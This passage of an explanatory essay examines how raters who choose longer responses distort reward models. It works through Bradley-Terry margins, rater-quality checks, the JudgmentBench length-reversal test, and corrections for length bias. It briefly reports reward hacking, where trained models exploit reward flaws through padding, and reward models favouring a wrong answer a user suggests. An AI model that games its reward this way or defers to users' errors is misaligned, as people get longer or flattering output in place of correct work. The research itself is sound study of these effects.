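Imagine three raters who each judge 20 pairs, where the better response is the longer one in ten pairs and the shorter one in the other ten. The first always takes the longer response. The second reads carefully and picks the better response 15 times. The third tosses a coin. For each rater, a developer can estimate a margin for the feature that guides the choices by taking the log-odds, with half a count added to each side:

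- The first rater chose the longer response 20 times out of 20, so the margin for length is $\ln\frac{20.5}{0.5}$, or 3.71.
- The second rater chose the better response 15 times out of 20, so the margin for quality is $\ln\frac{15.5}{5.5}$, or 1.04.
- The third rater's margin is about 0 for both features.

The rater who read nothing appears to have a preference more than three times as strong as the careful reader's. A developer who looked only at the size of the estimates would correctly judge the coin-tosser useless, but would mistake the rater who read nothing for the best of the three.

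#### Why the half count is needed

Without the added half counts, the first rater's margin has no finite estimate. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, chooses the margin that makes the observed choices most probable. If a rater picks the longer response all 20 times, the probability of those choices is $\sigma(m)^{20}$, where $m$ is the margin. This probability is 8% at a margin of 2, 87% at 5 and 99.9% at 10, and it keeps rising as the margin grows. The careful reader's estimate is finite because a very large margin would make that reader's five choices for the worse response almost impossible. The best-fitting margin for 15 choices out of 20 is 1.10, slightly more than the 1.04 that the half counts give.

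Statisticians have known about the problem since the 1950s. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses sports teams to illustrate a condition that L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist unless the teams can be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other. In the simplest case, the estimate for a player who has won at least once and never lost goes to infinity (*Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, 2023).

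A rater who always takes the longer response violates the condition. If he compares responses of 50, 100 and 200 words, the 200-word response never loses, so its score is infinite. One exception may not fix this. If he once picks the 50-word response over the 100-word one, those two get finite scores relative to each other, but the 200-word response still has no losses and an infinite score. If he instead once picks the 50-word response over the 200-word one, each response has a chain of wins over the others and all three scores become finite.

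*Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) describes adding a small count to each side as a common remedy. For a single choice rate, adding half a count to each side gives the same estimate as the more general Jeffreys-prior penalty. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2023) cites a proof that this penalty gives finite estimates even when maximum likelihood does not.

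The remedy makes the estimate finite, but its size then depends on the correction and on the amount of data. Adding a whole count to each side would give the first rater 3.04 instead of 3.71. His preference also appears stronger the longer he works without reading. The half-count estimate would be 5.30 after 100 choices for the longer response out of 100, and 7.60 after 1,000 out of 1,000. The careful reader's estimate would hardly change, at 1.10 after 750 good choices out of 1,000.

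#### When the separate estimates are combined

Pooling the ratings limits the length bonus because other raters sometimes choose the shorter response. Suppose ten raters each judge 20 pairs of equally good responses, and three of them always choose the longer one. The pooled length bonus is 0.62. If the developer instead estimates a margin for each rater and averages them, the margin is 3.71 for each of the three and about 0 for the other seven, so the average is 1.11. In the model of Ferrara and colleagues, too, the bias estimate grows without limit for a rater who always picks the side with the feature.

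Selecting raters for consistency can also enlarge the bonus. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are attentive, 20 toss coins and 20 pick the longer response. The length bonus between equally good responses is 0.41. If a repeat check removes the coin-tossers, the share of raters using the length shortcut rises from 20% to 25% and the bonus rises to 0.51. The break-even point stays at 0.69 because the coin-tossers' votes split evenly, so they never changed which response won.

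A stricter check might also remove the less steady half of the attentive raters, since careful people can waver on close pairs. That would leave 30 attentive raters and 20 who take the longer response. The shortcut share would be 40%, the length bonus 0.85 and the break-even point 1.61. Although the remaining raters would be the steadiest of the original 100, the reward model would be considerably more biased than if the developer had kept everyone.

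### Wrong feature and overstated strength

A shortcut can make the reward model reward the wrong feature or overstate how strongly people prefer a response. In the worked example, the first error occurs when the model scores the longer of two equally good responses 0.62 higher. The second occurs when the better response is also longer. The model correctly scores it higher, but by 1.46 instead of 1.

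Either error can occur alone. The spelling correction in Whitfill and Slocum's example earns a large margin from attentive raters, which overstates its importance but rewards the right feature. If 10% of judgements follow the length shortcut, the reward model learns a bonus of only 0.20 for the wrong feature.

The two errors also need different corrections. If a developer halves every margin, the length bonus falls from 0.62 to 0.31, but the break-even point stays at 0.92 because halving doesn't change the order of the responses. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant standard deviation. That standardizes the overall size of the scores but doesn't change the weight of length relative to everything else.

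Subtracting the length bonus does the opposite. In the example with a true margin of 1, taking 0.62 away from the longer response lowers the margin from 1.46 to 0.84 where the longer response is better, and raises it from 0.05 to 0.67 where the shorter one is better. This removes most of the favouritism, but both margins are now too small, as they would be with random inattention.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating choice rates as strength of preference. They accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But Bradley–Terry-style models don't distinguish such a rater from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices follow surface wording or the order of presentation.

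### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and relaxing them can make the effect smaller or larger.

The first is that shortcuts are all-or-nothing. The inattentive rater in the example ignores the content completely, as in strong satisficing. A rater who skims might notice a dangerous answer but let length decide closer cases. The model of Ferrara and colleagues describes the skimmer better, because the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If everyone had a length bias of 0.62, a longer response would tie with a shorter one when it was worse by 0.62 instead of 0.92. In the medicine example, the margin against a longer dangerous answer would be 3.98 instead of 0.81. The two versions give the same result for equally good responses but very different results for serious mistakes, so a developer would need pairs in which the longer response is obviously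 worse to find out which one applies.

The second assumption is that the inattentive raters share one rule. If 20% of judgements go to the longer response and 10% to the shorter one, the length bonus falls from 0.62 to 0.20. If the two habits are equally common, they cancel, and the pooled choices look like coin tosses. Different rules can also reinforce each other. If 15% of judgements follow length and 15% follow formatting, the bonus is again 0.62 when the longer response is also the one with a list. The evidence on length and lists suggests that raters' habits mostly favour more text and more structure.

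The third assumption is that the reward model can fit each pair separately. A real reward model gives each response one score, so the margins between responses have to add up. Suppose three responses are equally good but differ in length, and 30% of judgements follow the shortcut. Raters choose the longer response 65% of the time in every pair, so each of the three margins should be 0.62. But if the long response scores 0.62 above the medium one, and the medium one 0.62 above the short one, the long response must score 1.24 above the short one, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise puts neighbouring responses 0.42 apart and the longest and shortest 0.83 apart.

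Shapira and colleagues calculate how much error in the reward model's predictions their result can tolerate. If all the choice rates are between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, a bias of more than 0.56 in the average log-odds guarantees that the reward model gives the favoured kind of response a higher average score. A length bonus of 0.62 is just above that threshold. A bonus below 0.56 might still produce the same result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data.

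A reward model gives each response a single score, so margins add up across comparisons and can become much larger than any single comparison supports. Suppose a dataset contains five equally good responses of increasing length, and raters only compare responses next to each other in length, choosing the longer one 65% of the time. Each step adds 0.62, so the longest response scores 2.5 above the shortest. The reward model would predict that people choose the longest over the shortest 92% of the time, but the same raters would choose it 65% of the time if they compared the two directly.

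## How can a shortcut be told apart from a real preference?

A rater who always picks the longer response can rank any set of responses without contradicting himself. Economists often infer preferences from choices alone, and by that standard his preference is as good as anyone's. It isn't obvious why a developer should put more trust in a careful reader whose choices are less consistent.

The developer wants to know which response a person would rather have after reading both. A rule such as choosing the longer response is good evidence of that only if the rater would still follow it after reading them. A rater who follows it to get through a queue of tasks does have a preference, but it is for finishing sooner. Users have no such queue, so the developer learns nothing about them from that preference.

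### Three readings of "always longer"

Anna, Ben and Carla, the three raters who favoured longer responses for different reasons, would be hardest to tell apart if each chose the longer response every time. Carla's choices belong in the data because some users like detail as she does. Ben's do too, because he is choosing for quality, and length is a reliable sign of quality on the pairs he sees. Only Anna chooses the longer response to save effort.

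A fourth rater might start out reading, like Ben, then notice the pattern and stop. His ratings would be right for as long as the pattern held, but he would now be using Anna's method.

On ordinary pairs they all make the same choices. A developer can separate them only by changing the pairs or the working conditions.

| What the developer does | Carla, who likes detail | Ben, who follows quality | Anna, who saves effort |
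|---|---|---|---|
| Pads the longer response with repetition | Has no reason to pick it | Picks the shorter one | Picks the longer one |
| Puts a serious error in the longer response | Picks the shorter one, unless detail matters more to her than accuracy | Picks the shorter one | Picks the longer one |
| Adds correct detail that nobody needs | Picks the longer one | Has little preference | Picks the longer one |
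| Warns the rater to read carefully | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | May rely less on length |

Researchers who study consumer choices have faced the same problem, because some people decide by one feature, such as always taking the fastest route, and use the others only to break ties. These choices are called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that many respondents used such rules in a survey on the value of rural landscapes in Ireland. The usual models assume that people weigh every feature against the others. Campbell and colleagues warn that ignoring the simple rules leads to systematic errors in estimates of what people would pay.

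A person whose choices always follow one feature may still be weighing all of them. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) examined such people in three travel datasets and compared their choices with how important they found the deciding feature. The paper's subtitle names two explanations other than a shortcut. "Steep indifference curves" would mean that a traveller would give up a lot of money to save a few minutes. "Insufficient scale extensions" would mean that the survey never offered a price difference large enough to change her mind. We learn little about how a traveller decides if she takes the faster train whenever it costs €2 more, but if she still takes it at €200 more, she either values speed very highly or hasn't looked at the price.

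The equivalent test for a rater is a pair in which the longer response is much worse. Asking raters how much length matters to them is less useful, because the PRISM participants' stated reasons had little to do with the measurable features of the responses they chose.

### Repeated, swapped and reworded items

Most checks on raters test for carelessness in general. The table shows how three raters who never read the responses would do on five of these checks if the developer shuffles which response appears on the left.

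| Check | Tosses a coin | Always picks the left | Always picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair again, same order: repeats the choice | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same pair, sides swapped: picks the same response | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Planted pairs where the longer response is right 80% of the time: correct | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Planted pairs where the shorter response is always right: correct | 50% | 50% | 0% |
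| Average run of choices on the same side | 2 | Never ends | 2 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests of whether a rater gives the same answer at different times, with different wording, in a different order, and across items about the same underlying value. They treat a match rate near 50% on repeated items as a sign that the rater has no real preference, and suspect that order effects come from low effort. They also suggest weighting raters in training based on their scores. But a rater who always chooses by length would get the maximum score on the tests of time and order.

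The same researchers tried parts of this scheme on two public datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The rate was 55% in a wider count of about 44,000 similar pairs in the same paper, so it depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand and judged that 25, including the stock greeting with its three different scores, gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. Another 14 involved responses that a reasonable person could see in two ways, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Four looked like misreadings. In one of those, the model had repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 47 once and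 1 another time. The 47 suggests that the rater hadn't read the response.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, raters scored the prompt the researchers considered less harmful more than 15 points higher.

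Inattention could explain these inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear-cut items. This is fair evidence that carelessness isn't the full explanation. However, an attention check usually tests whether someone read one instruction, which is much easier than weighing two long responses, so a person can pass it and skim everything else. The finding also suggests that attentive people can be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters could remove attentive ones.

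Consistency checks also miss the rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues say that finding such cases takes other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they read the instructions or testing whether groups of people respond differently to the same item. They are discussing sincere differences of meaning, but Anna's case is similar because in practice she has taken "better" to mean "longer".

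They also note that they examined only the PRISM ratings that conflicted, so they can't say how often a consistent rating had no preference behind it. Ratings from anyone who always used the same shortcut would be among those they didn't examine.

### Agreement with other raters

*JudgmentBench*, a test set of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, shows how well a length rule can do on an agreement check. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write excellent, good and intermediate answers by prompting it for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then worked on the tasks. For about half of the completed tasks, they compared the answers in pairs, which produced 1,530 choices.

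The lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. That answer was nearly always longer, so always choosing the longer one would have selected it 99.3% of the time.

When two lawyers judged the same task and the same two levels, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. A rater who always chose the longer answer, without reading either one, would have agreed with a lawyer about 67% of the time, and so would have scored higher than a typical lawyer on an agreement check.

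This follows from simple arithmetic. If each lawyer independently picks the higher level with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

while someone who always picks the higher level agrees with a lawyer with probability $p$. At $p = 0.669$ the formula gives 55.7%, close to the actual figure. For any $p$ between one half and 1, the person who never varies agrees with the others more than they agree among themselves. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which may have lowered their agreement somewhat, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

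Agreement is still good at finding coin-tossers, and people whose shortcut is unpopular, such as always taking the shorter response.

### Planted questions with known answers

A developer can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. If the longer response is the right answer in a share $k$ of these planted questions, a rater who always picks the longer one will pass a share $k$ of them, however hard the questions are.

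*JudgmentBench* is an extreme case. If a company had used its pairs as planted questions, with the higher level as the right answer, the length rule would have scored 99.3% and the lawyers 66.9%. Less experienced lawyers would also have scored better than senior ones, since those with four to seven years of practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. Senior lawyers may have judged these answers less well or been less impressed by length, and we can't tell which from the scores.

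If the longer answer is right in half of the test questions and the shorter one in the other half, a rater who always picks the longer answer scores 50%, the same as one who guesses at random. But all his mistakes fall on the questions where the shorter answer is right, so a developer should score the two kinds of question separately to tell these raters apart.

Planted questions where the shorter response is right matter most for catching raters who only sometimes use the shortcut of choosing the longer response. Suppose a careful rater gets 90% of planted questions right, and a second rater is just as careful on 70% of questions but chooses the longer response on the rest. If the longer response is right in 80% of the planted questions, the second rater scores 87%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 90%. On the questions where the shorter response is right, he scores 63%. With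 12 such questions, a developer who flagged anyone with eight or fewer right answers would catch about 70% of raters like him and wrongly flag about 3% of the careful ones.

Hays, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, asked 6,832 Mechanical Turk workers about their health and included two diseases that don't exist. The 996 workers (15%) who claimed to have at least one of them reported an average of 15 conditions each, compared with 4 for everyone else, so many were probably saying yes to most things.

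The reversed questions in the same survey also exposed these 996 people. On the seven scales whose questions all pointed the same way, their Cronbach's alpha was between 0.65 and 0.80, which many researchers would accept. On the sleep scale, where two of the four questions pointed the other way, their alpha was −0.27, compared with 0.84 for everyone else.

A rater who passes a check once may still fail a later one. Hays and colleagues followed up with workers with back pain who hadn't claimed to have a fake disease. Of the 1,031 who took a second survey three months later, 59 (6%) claimed one. Hays and colleagues also warn that the fake-disease question will stop working as word of it spreads. Raters could likewise learn to look out for short correct answers.

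A more basic limit of planted questions is that they need a right answer. A rater may check the facts on a medical question and still choose between two poems or two emails by length, and developers can't write an answer key for that kind of choice.

### Runs of identical choices and response times

Counting identical answers in a row is easy because it needs no extra questions. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) point out in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, a white paper for organizational psychologists, that this check finds only one kind of low effort, and they recommend combining several checks. In paired comparisons with shuffled sides, counting repeated answers misses raters who choose by length.

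A developer could instead count how many times in a row a rater chooses the longer response. A careful rater who chooses it 65% of the time has about a 1% chance of doing so ten times in a row, and about a 1 in 400,000 chance of doing so 30 times in a row. But a rater like Carla, who chooses it 95% of the time because she likes detail, has about a one in five chance of doing so 30 times in a row. A long run is therefore a good reason to look at a rater more closely, but not to dismiss her.

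Checks of this kind often perform worse in practice than in simulations. In *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) simulated careless people who repeated a fixed sequence, such as 1-2-3-1-2-3, through a 60-item personality questionnaire. Counting identical answers in a row caught 20% of them, and a standard outlier test caught 3%. Both methods depend on careless people looking unusual in a particular way. A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples caught 93%.

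In one experiment, 361 people were asked to answer normally and 244 to rush through without reading carefully. In test groups where 10% were careless, the older methods caught between 11% and 38% of the careless people. The best machine-learning model, which also used response times, caught 60%, but 81% of the people it flagged had been answering normally, so a developer who fired everyone flagged by a model like this would mostly fire the wrong people. People told to be careless may differ from people who are bored, so the exact figures may not apply to paid raters.

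Response times can also miss careless raters. Bowling and colleagues describe a common cut-off of two seconds per survey question, below which nobody could have read the question properly. In the survey by Hays and colleagues, people who claimed to have fake diseases took 27 minutes on average, against 19 for the others, and nobody in the sample answered faster than one second per question. The researchers suggest that workers know clients reject surveys completed too fast. Raters who are timed have the same reason to wait before clicking.

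Time can still indicate effort when the material is long. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read about 480 words, but in half of the comparisons the two answers differed by roughly 600 words or more. Many lawyers were probably skimming, though each answer appeared in two comparisons and only had to be read once.

*JudgmentBench* suggests that the lawyers may have saved time partly by favouring longer answers, but its breakdown by speed gives this little support. The higher-level answer was almost always the longer one, so lawyers who leaned on length when they hurried should have favoured it more often in the quicker evaluations. Instead, they favoured it 64.9% of the time in the quicker half and 70.8% in the slower half. The difference is small and could be chance, but it looks more like extra noise in the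 quicker ratings than a greater reliance on length.

### Reversing which response is longer

*JudgmentBench* also tested length directly by having twelve of the lawyers rejudge 300 pairs they had already judged once. The researchers kept the excellent answer in each pair and replaced the good or intermediate one with a new lower-level answer from the same AI model. The new answer was meant to exceed the excellent one by as many words as the old answer had fallen short of it. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old one 600, the target was 1,400. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer.

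| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers went from clearly preferring the excellent answers to slightly preferring the others. The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41).

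To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. If $L$ is the part associated with length and $Q$ is everything else, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is half the drop, or 13.3 points. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. The researchers' interval for this share is wide, from 44% to 94%. It is based on only 12 lawyers and doesn't account for some pairs coming from the same task. The choice of scale matters much less, because the same calculation in log-odds gives 65%.

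To apply the shortcut model from the previous section, suppose the lawyers took the longer answer regardless of content in a share $s$ of judgements and weighed both answers in the rest. The drop then equals $s$, because all the shortcut judgements go to the excellent answer before the reversal and none do afterwards. Under this model, the lawyers followed the shortcut in 27% of judgements and picked the excellent answer in about 60% of the rest. The 27% is close to the 30% in the worked examples, but it's an upper estimate because it attributes the whole drop to the shortcut.

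The researchers warn against reading their 66% as bias. A longer answer may contain more useful analysis, since good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and competing interpretations. Rewriting the lower-level answers may also have changed more than their length. A model asked for 1,400 words instead of 600 could well include points it had left out before, which would give Ben and Carla a good reason to change their minds.

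The size of the length difference is another clue. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words), then 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% as the gap grew. The researchers found no evidence that a bigger gap made the choice more likely, which they consider compatible with people responding more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. That would fit Anna, who needs only a glance, better than Carla, who should value a lot of extra detail more than a little. However, even Carla may not want an answer that is 2,000 words longer.

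A reversed-length test therefore shows how much choices depend on length and what goes with it. The test can separate Anna from Ben and Carla only if the extra words are worthless, as in the padded responses that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. Those raters had been warned and checked, though, and nobody has published the same test on tired raters. A developer could give padded pairs to the same people early and late in a shift. If they chose the padded response more often late in the shift, that would be hard to explain as taste.

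### Models that allow for shortcut users

A developer can fit a statistical model instead of setting special tasks. The model sorts raters into hidden classes, one of them for raters who use a shortcut, by calculating how likely each rater's choices would be under each class.

Suppose 10% of raters use a shortcut and always choose the longer response, 10% like detail and choose the longer response 95% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 65% of the time. If a rater chooses the longer response in all 20 comparisons, the chance that she is using the shortcut rises from 10% to 74%. There is a 26% chance that she likes detail, and almost no chance that she belongs to the other 80%.

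The 74% depends on an assumption about how steady an honest preference is, which is what the developer wanted to find out. The model separates the shortcut user from the detail-lover only because the detail-lover is assumed to waver 5% of the time. If she wavers 1% of the time instead, the figure falls to 55%, and if she never wavers, the model can't separate them at all.

A few informative pairs are much better than a long series of ordinary ones for telling a shortcut from a real preference. Suppose the same rater also sees four pairs in which the longer response contains an obvious error, and that someone who really prefers detail would still choose the longer one 20% of the time. If the rater chooses it all four times, the probability that she is using a shortcut rises from 74% to over 99.9%. The original *JudgmentBench* pairs would be almost useless for this purpose, since the longer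 response was also the one intended to be better in 99.3% of them.

### What is left after removing inconsistent raters

Removing raters who contradict themselves sounds harmless, but it changes the mix of those who stay. Suppose a share $s$ of raters always takes the longer response and therefore always passes a repeat check. If everyone else passes with probability $a$, the share of shortcut users among those who remain is

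$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,a}$$

If shortcut users always pass a consistency check, their share among the raters who pass is larger than their starting share whenever anyone else fails. Suppose the check repeats ten pairs and requires eight matching choices. A careful rater who repeats 68% of her choices, the rate in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, passes 33% of the time. If 10% of raters started out as shortcut users, they will make up 25% of those who pass. Even if careful raters repeat 80% of their choices, only 68% of them pass, and shortcut users make up 14% of those who pass.

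The check does remove coin-tossers, who pass only 5% of the time, but they were the less harmful group.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results are good evidence that inconsistent raters differ from the rest in more than noise, but they don't show that the new verdicts are better. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

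Their measure of inconsistency may also reward a shortcut. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same rater's scores. They took low variation within a theme as a sign of stable preferences. A rater who gave every prompt about child harm a 95 without reading further would do very well on this measure, and better than one who read closely and scored a mild prompt well below a graphic one on the same subject. It is unknown how many of the consistent raters were going by topic.

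It can help to ask planted questions, in which the shorter response is right, before running the repeat check. Take the example where 10% of raters choose the longer response and careful raters repeat 68% of their choices. If the planted questions removed nine in ten of the shortcut users and 3% of the others, shortcut users would make up about 3% of the raters who passed the repeat check, instead of 25%. The repeat check would still remove two thirds of the careful raters, so the developer might do better to skip it.

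## What does training do with these margins, and can the reward model be corrected?

A reward margin affects users only once a developer trains a language model on the scores. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a penalty usually limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal result. If the starting model writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, its score is $r(y)$ and the strength of the penalty is $\beta$, the trained model writes it with a probability proportional to

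$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the margin between them. Suppose two equally good responses are equally likely under the starting model, and the longer one gets a bonus of 0.62, which corresponds to raters choosing it 65% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model also writes the longer one 65% of the time. Weakening the penalty raises that share to 78% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$.

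Ferrara and colleagues produced a jump of this size with simulated raters who favoured responses signed with certain names. When two responses differed only in a race-coded name, the raters chose the favoured kind of name about 67% of the time. A small language model trained on the raters' choices by direct preference optimization (DPO) went from using the favoured kind in 52% of its signatures to 99%.

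Training can also easily make responses longer, because the starting model already writes long ones fairly often. Suppose it answers a hard question with a short wrong response 79.9% of the time, a long wrong one 20% of the time and a correct one 0.1% of the time, and the scores are 0, 0.62 and 2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training raises the long wrong response to 45%. The correct response reaches only 3.5% despite its higher score, because it was so rare at the start.

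### Early findings on length

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that this kind of training makes responses longer, and mostly blamed the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced the effect to the reward models in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained versions of Meta's Llama-7B on three sets of preference data. The first (WebGPT) contained people's choices between long answers to questions, and the second used upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange. The third (RLCD) had no raters, because its creators generated the better and worse responses by changing a model's instructions.

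To separate length from other factors, Singhal and colleagues compared the scores of similar-length responses before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Length before training | Length after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against the starting model, learned reward | Wins against the starting model, length-only reward |
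|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the WebGPT data, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. The length-only formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets, which suggests that the reward models contributed little beyond length. The judges in these comparisons were AI models that simulate human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour length themselves.

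The judges in the length-only experiment appear to have rewarded more than length. The longest of eight responses from the untrained WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while responses from the model trained on the length-only formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetition and other degenerate ways of writing more, so the model learned to be more descriptive.

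Another early response was to combine several reward models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in the reward. An ensemble can reduce errors that differ between models, but if all the models learn from the same ratings, a shortcut in those ratings will probably affect all of them.

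### What newer reward models favour

Newer reward models no longer simply reward length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one older. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. If length didn't matter, a reward model would score the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

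The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite problem and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have introduced a bias against long answers.

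Other cues still affect the newer models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the four newer models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 58% of cases, and the older one did so in 63%.

Training a language model can still lengthen its responses considerably. When Ferrara and colleagues trained two models with DPO directly on the human choices in MultiPref, average length rose from 289 to 385 tokens in one and from 310 to 378 in the larger one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with one of the newer reward models, and its responses grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, but the comparison isn't fair because that run was short and capped responses at 256 tokens.

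### What the raters contributed and what the reward model added

In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where attentive people mostly disliked padding, four reward models trained on the same large collection of preference data scored the same pairs. An AI model made each pair by adding a feature to a response and then removing it, so both versions were rewrites and any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out.

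People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models did not favor lists or flattery more than people did. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the majority choice of the three human judges in 39.4% of cases.

Part of such a gap can arise without any new error in the reward model. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, its margin is only 0.20, but the reward model will score it higher every time. This exaggerates a preference but can't reverse it. People rejected the padded version about two thirds of the time, yet the reward models favoured it, so something else must have contributed.

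The raters behind the training data may have read less carefully than the people in the experiment, who had to justify their choices. Or they may have read carefully and chosen long responses for the useful material in them rather than for their length, and the reward model learned to reward length whether or not that material was there.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' training data somewhat supports the second explanation. In a sample of 2,500 examples, the correlation between length and people's choices was about the same as in the rewritten pairs. When only one response contained jargon, the raters in the training data chose that response 54.4% of the time, far more often than the careful judges did. Jargon in ordinary responses may accompany real expertise, whereas in the rewritten pairs it only made a simple answer harder to read.

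None of these studies traces a reward model's length bias to inattentive raters. Ferrara and colleagues estimate how much each rater favours length, but don't measure how carefully each rater read. The RLCD result shows that length bias can arise without inattentive raters, since the scores of the reward model trained on its automatic labels had a correlation of 0.67 with length. A researcher could measure how much tired raters contribute by collecting choices on the same pairs from rested and tired raters, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the two models' scores for padded responses.

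### Corrections after the ratings are in

Developers often can't collect the ratings again, so most corrections change the data, the training formula or the finished reward model.

#### Balancing the data by length

The simplest correction is to select pairs so that the longer response loses as often as it wins at every size of length gap. In the earlier example, where 30% of judgements follow the shortcut and the better response is longer in half the pairs, this has the same effect as subtracting the 0.62 length bonus from every margin in favour of the longer response.

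Singhal and colleagues found that balancing removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, taking it from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, it fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), so balancing doesn't always remove the bias it targets.

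The drop on WebGPT means this reward model had learned little from the raters except length. The raters may have chosen by length or valued information that usually came with it, and balancing treats both as bias.

#### Scoring length separately

Another method, ODIN (2024), has the reward model produce two scores, one meant to absorb the effect of length and one for everything else. The developer then trains the language model only on the second. The split depends on what correlates with length in the data, so if detailed answers are both longer and better, some of the credit for detail will end up in the discarded length score.

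A simpler correction leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from each response's score the average score of responses of that length. Lamparth and colleagues retested one such method, by Huang and colleagues (2025), on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

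The second figure matters more for training, because a language model learns which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. Some prompts need long responses, so a correction fitted to all prompts together confuses differences between prompts with differences between responses. On a set of mathematics problems, using the corrected scores to choose the best response reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one of the models.

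#### Teaching the reward model with altered responses

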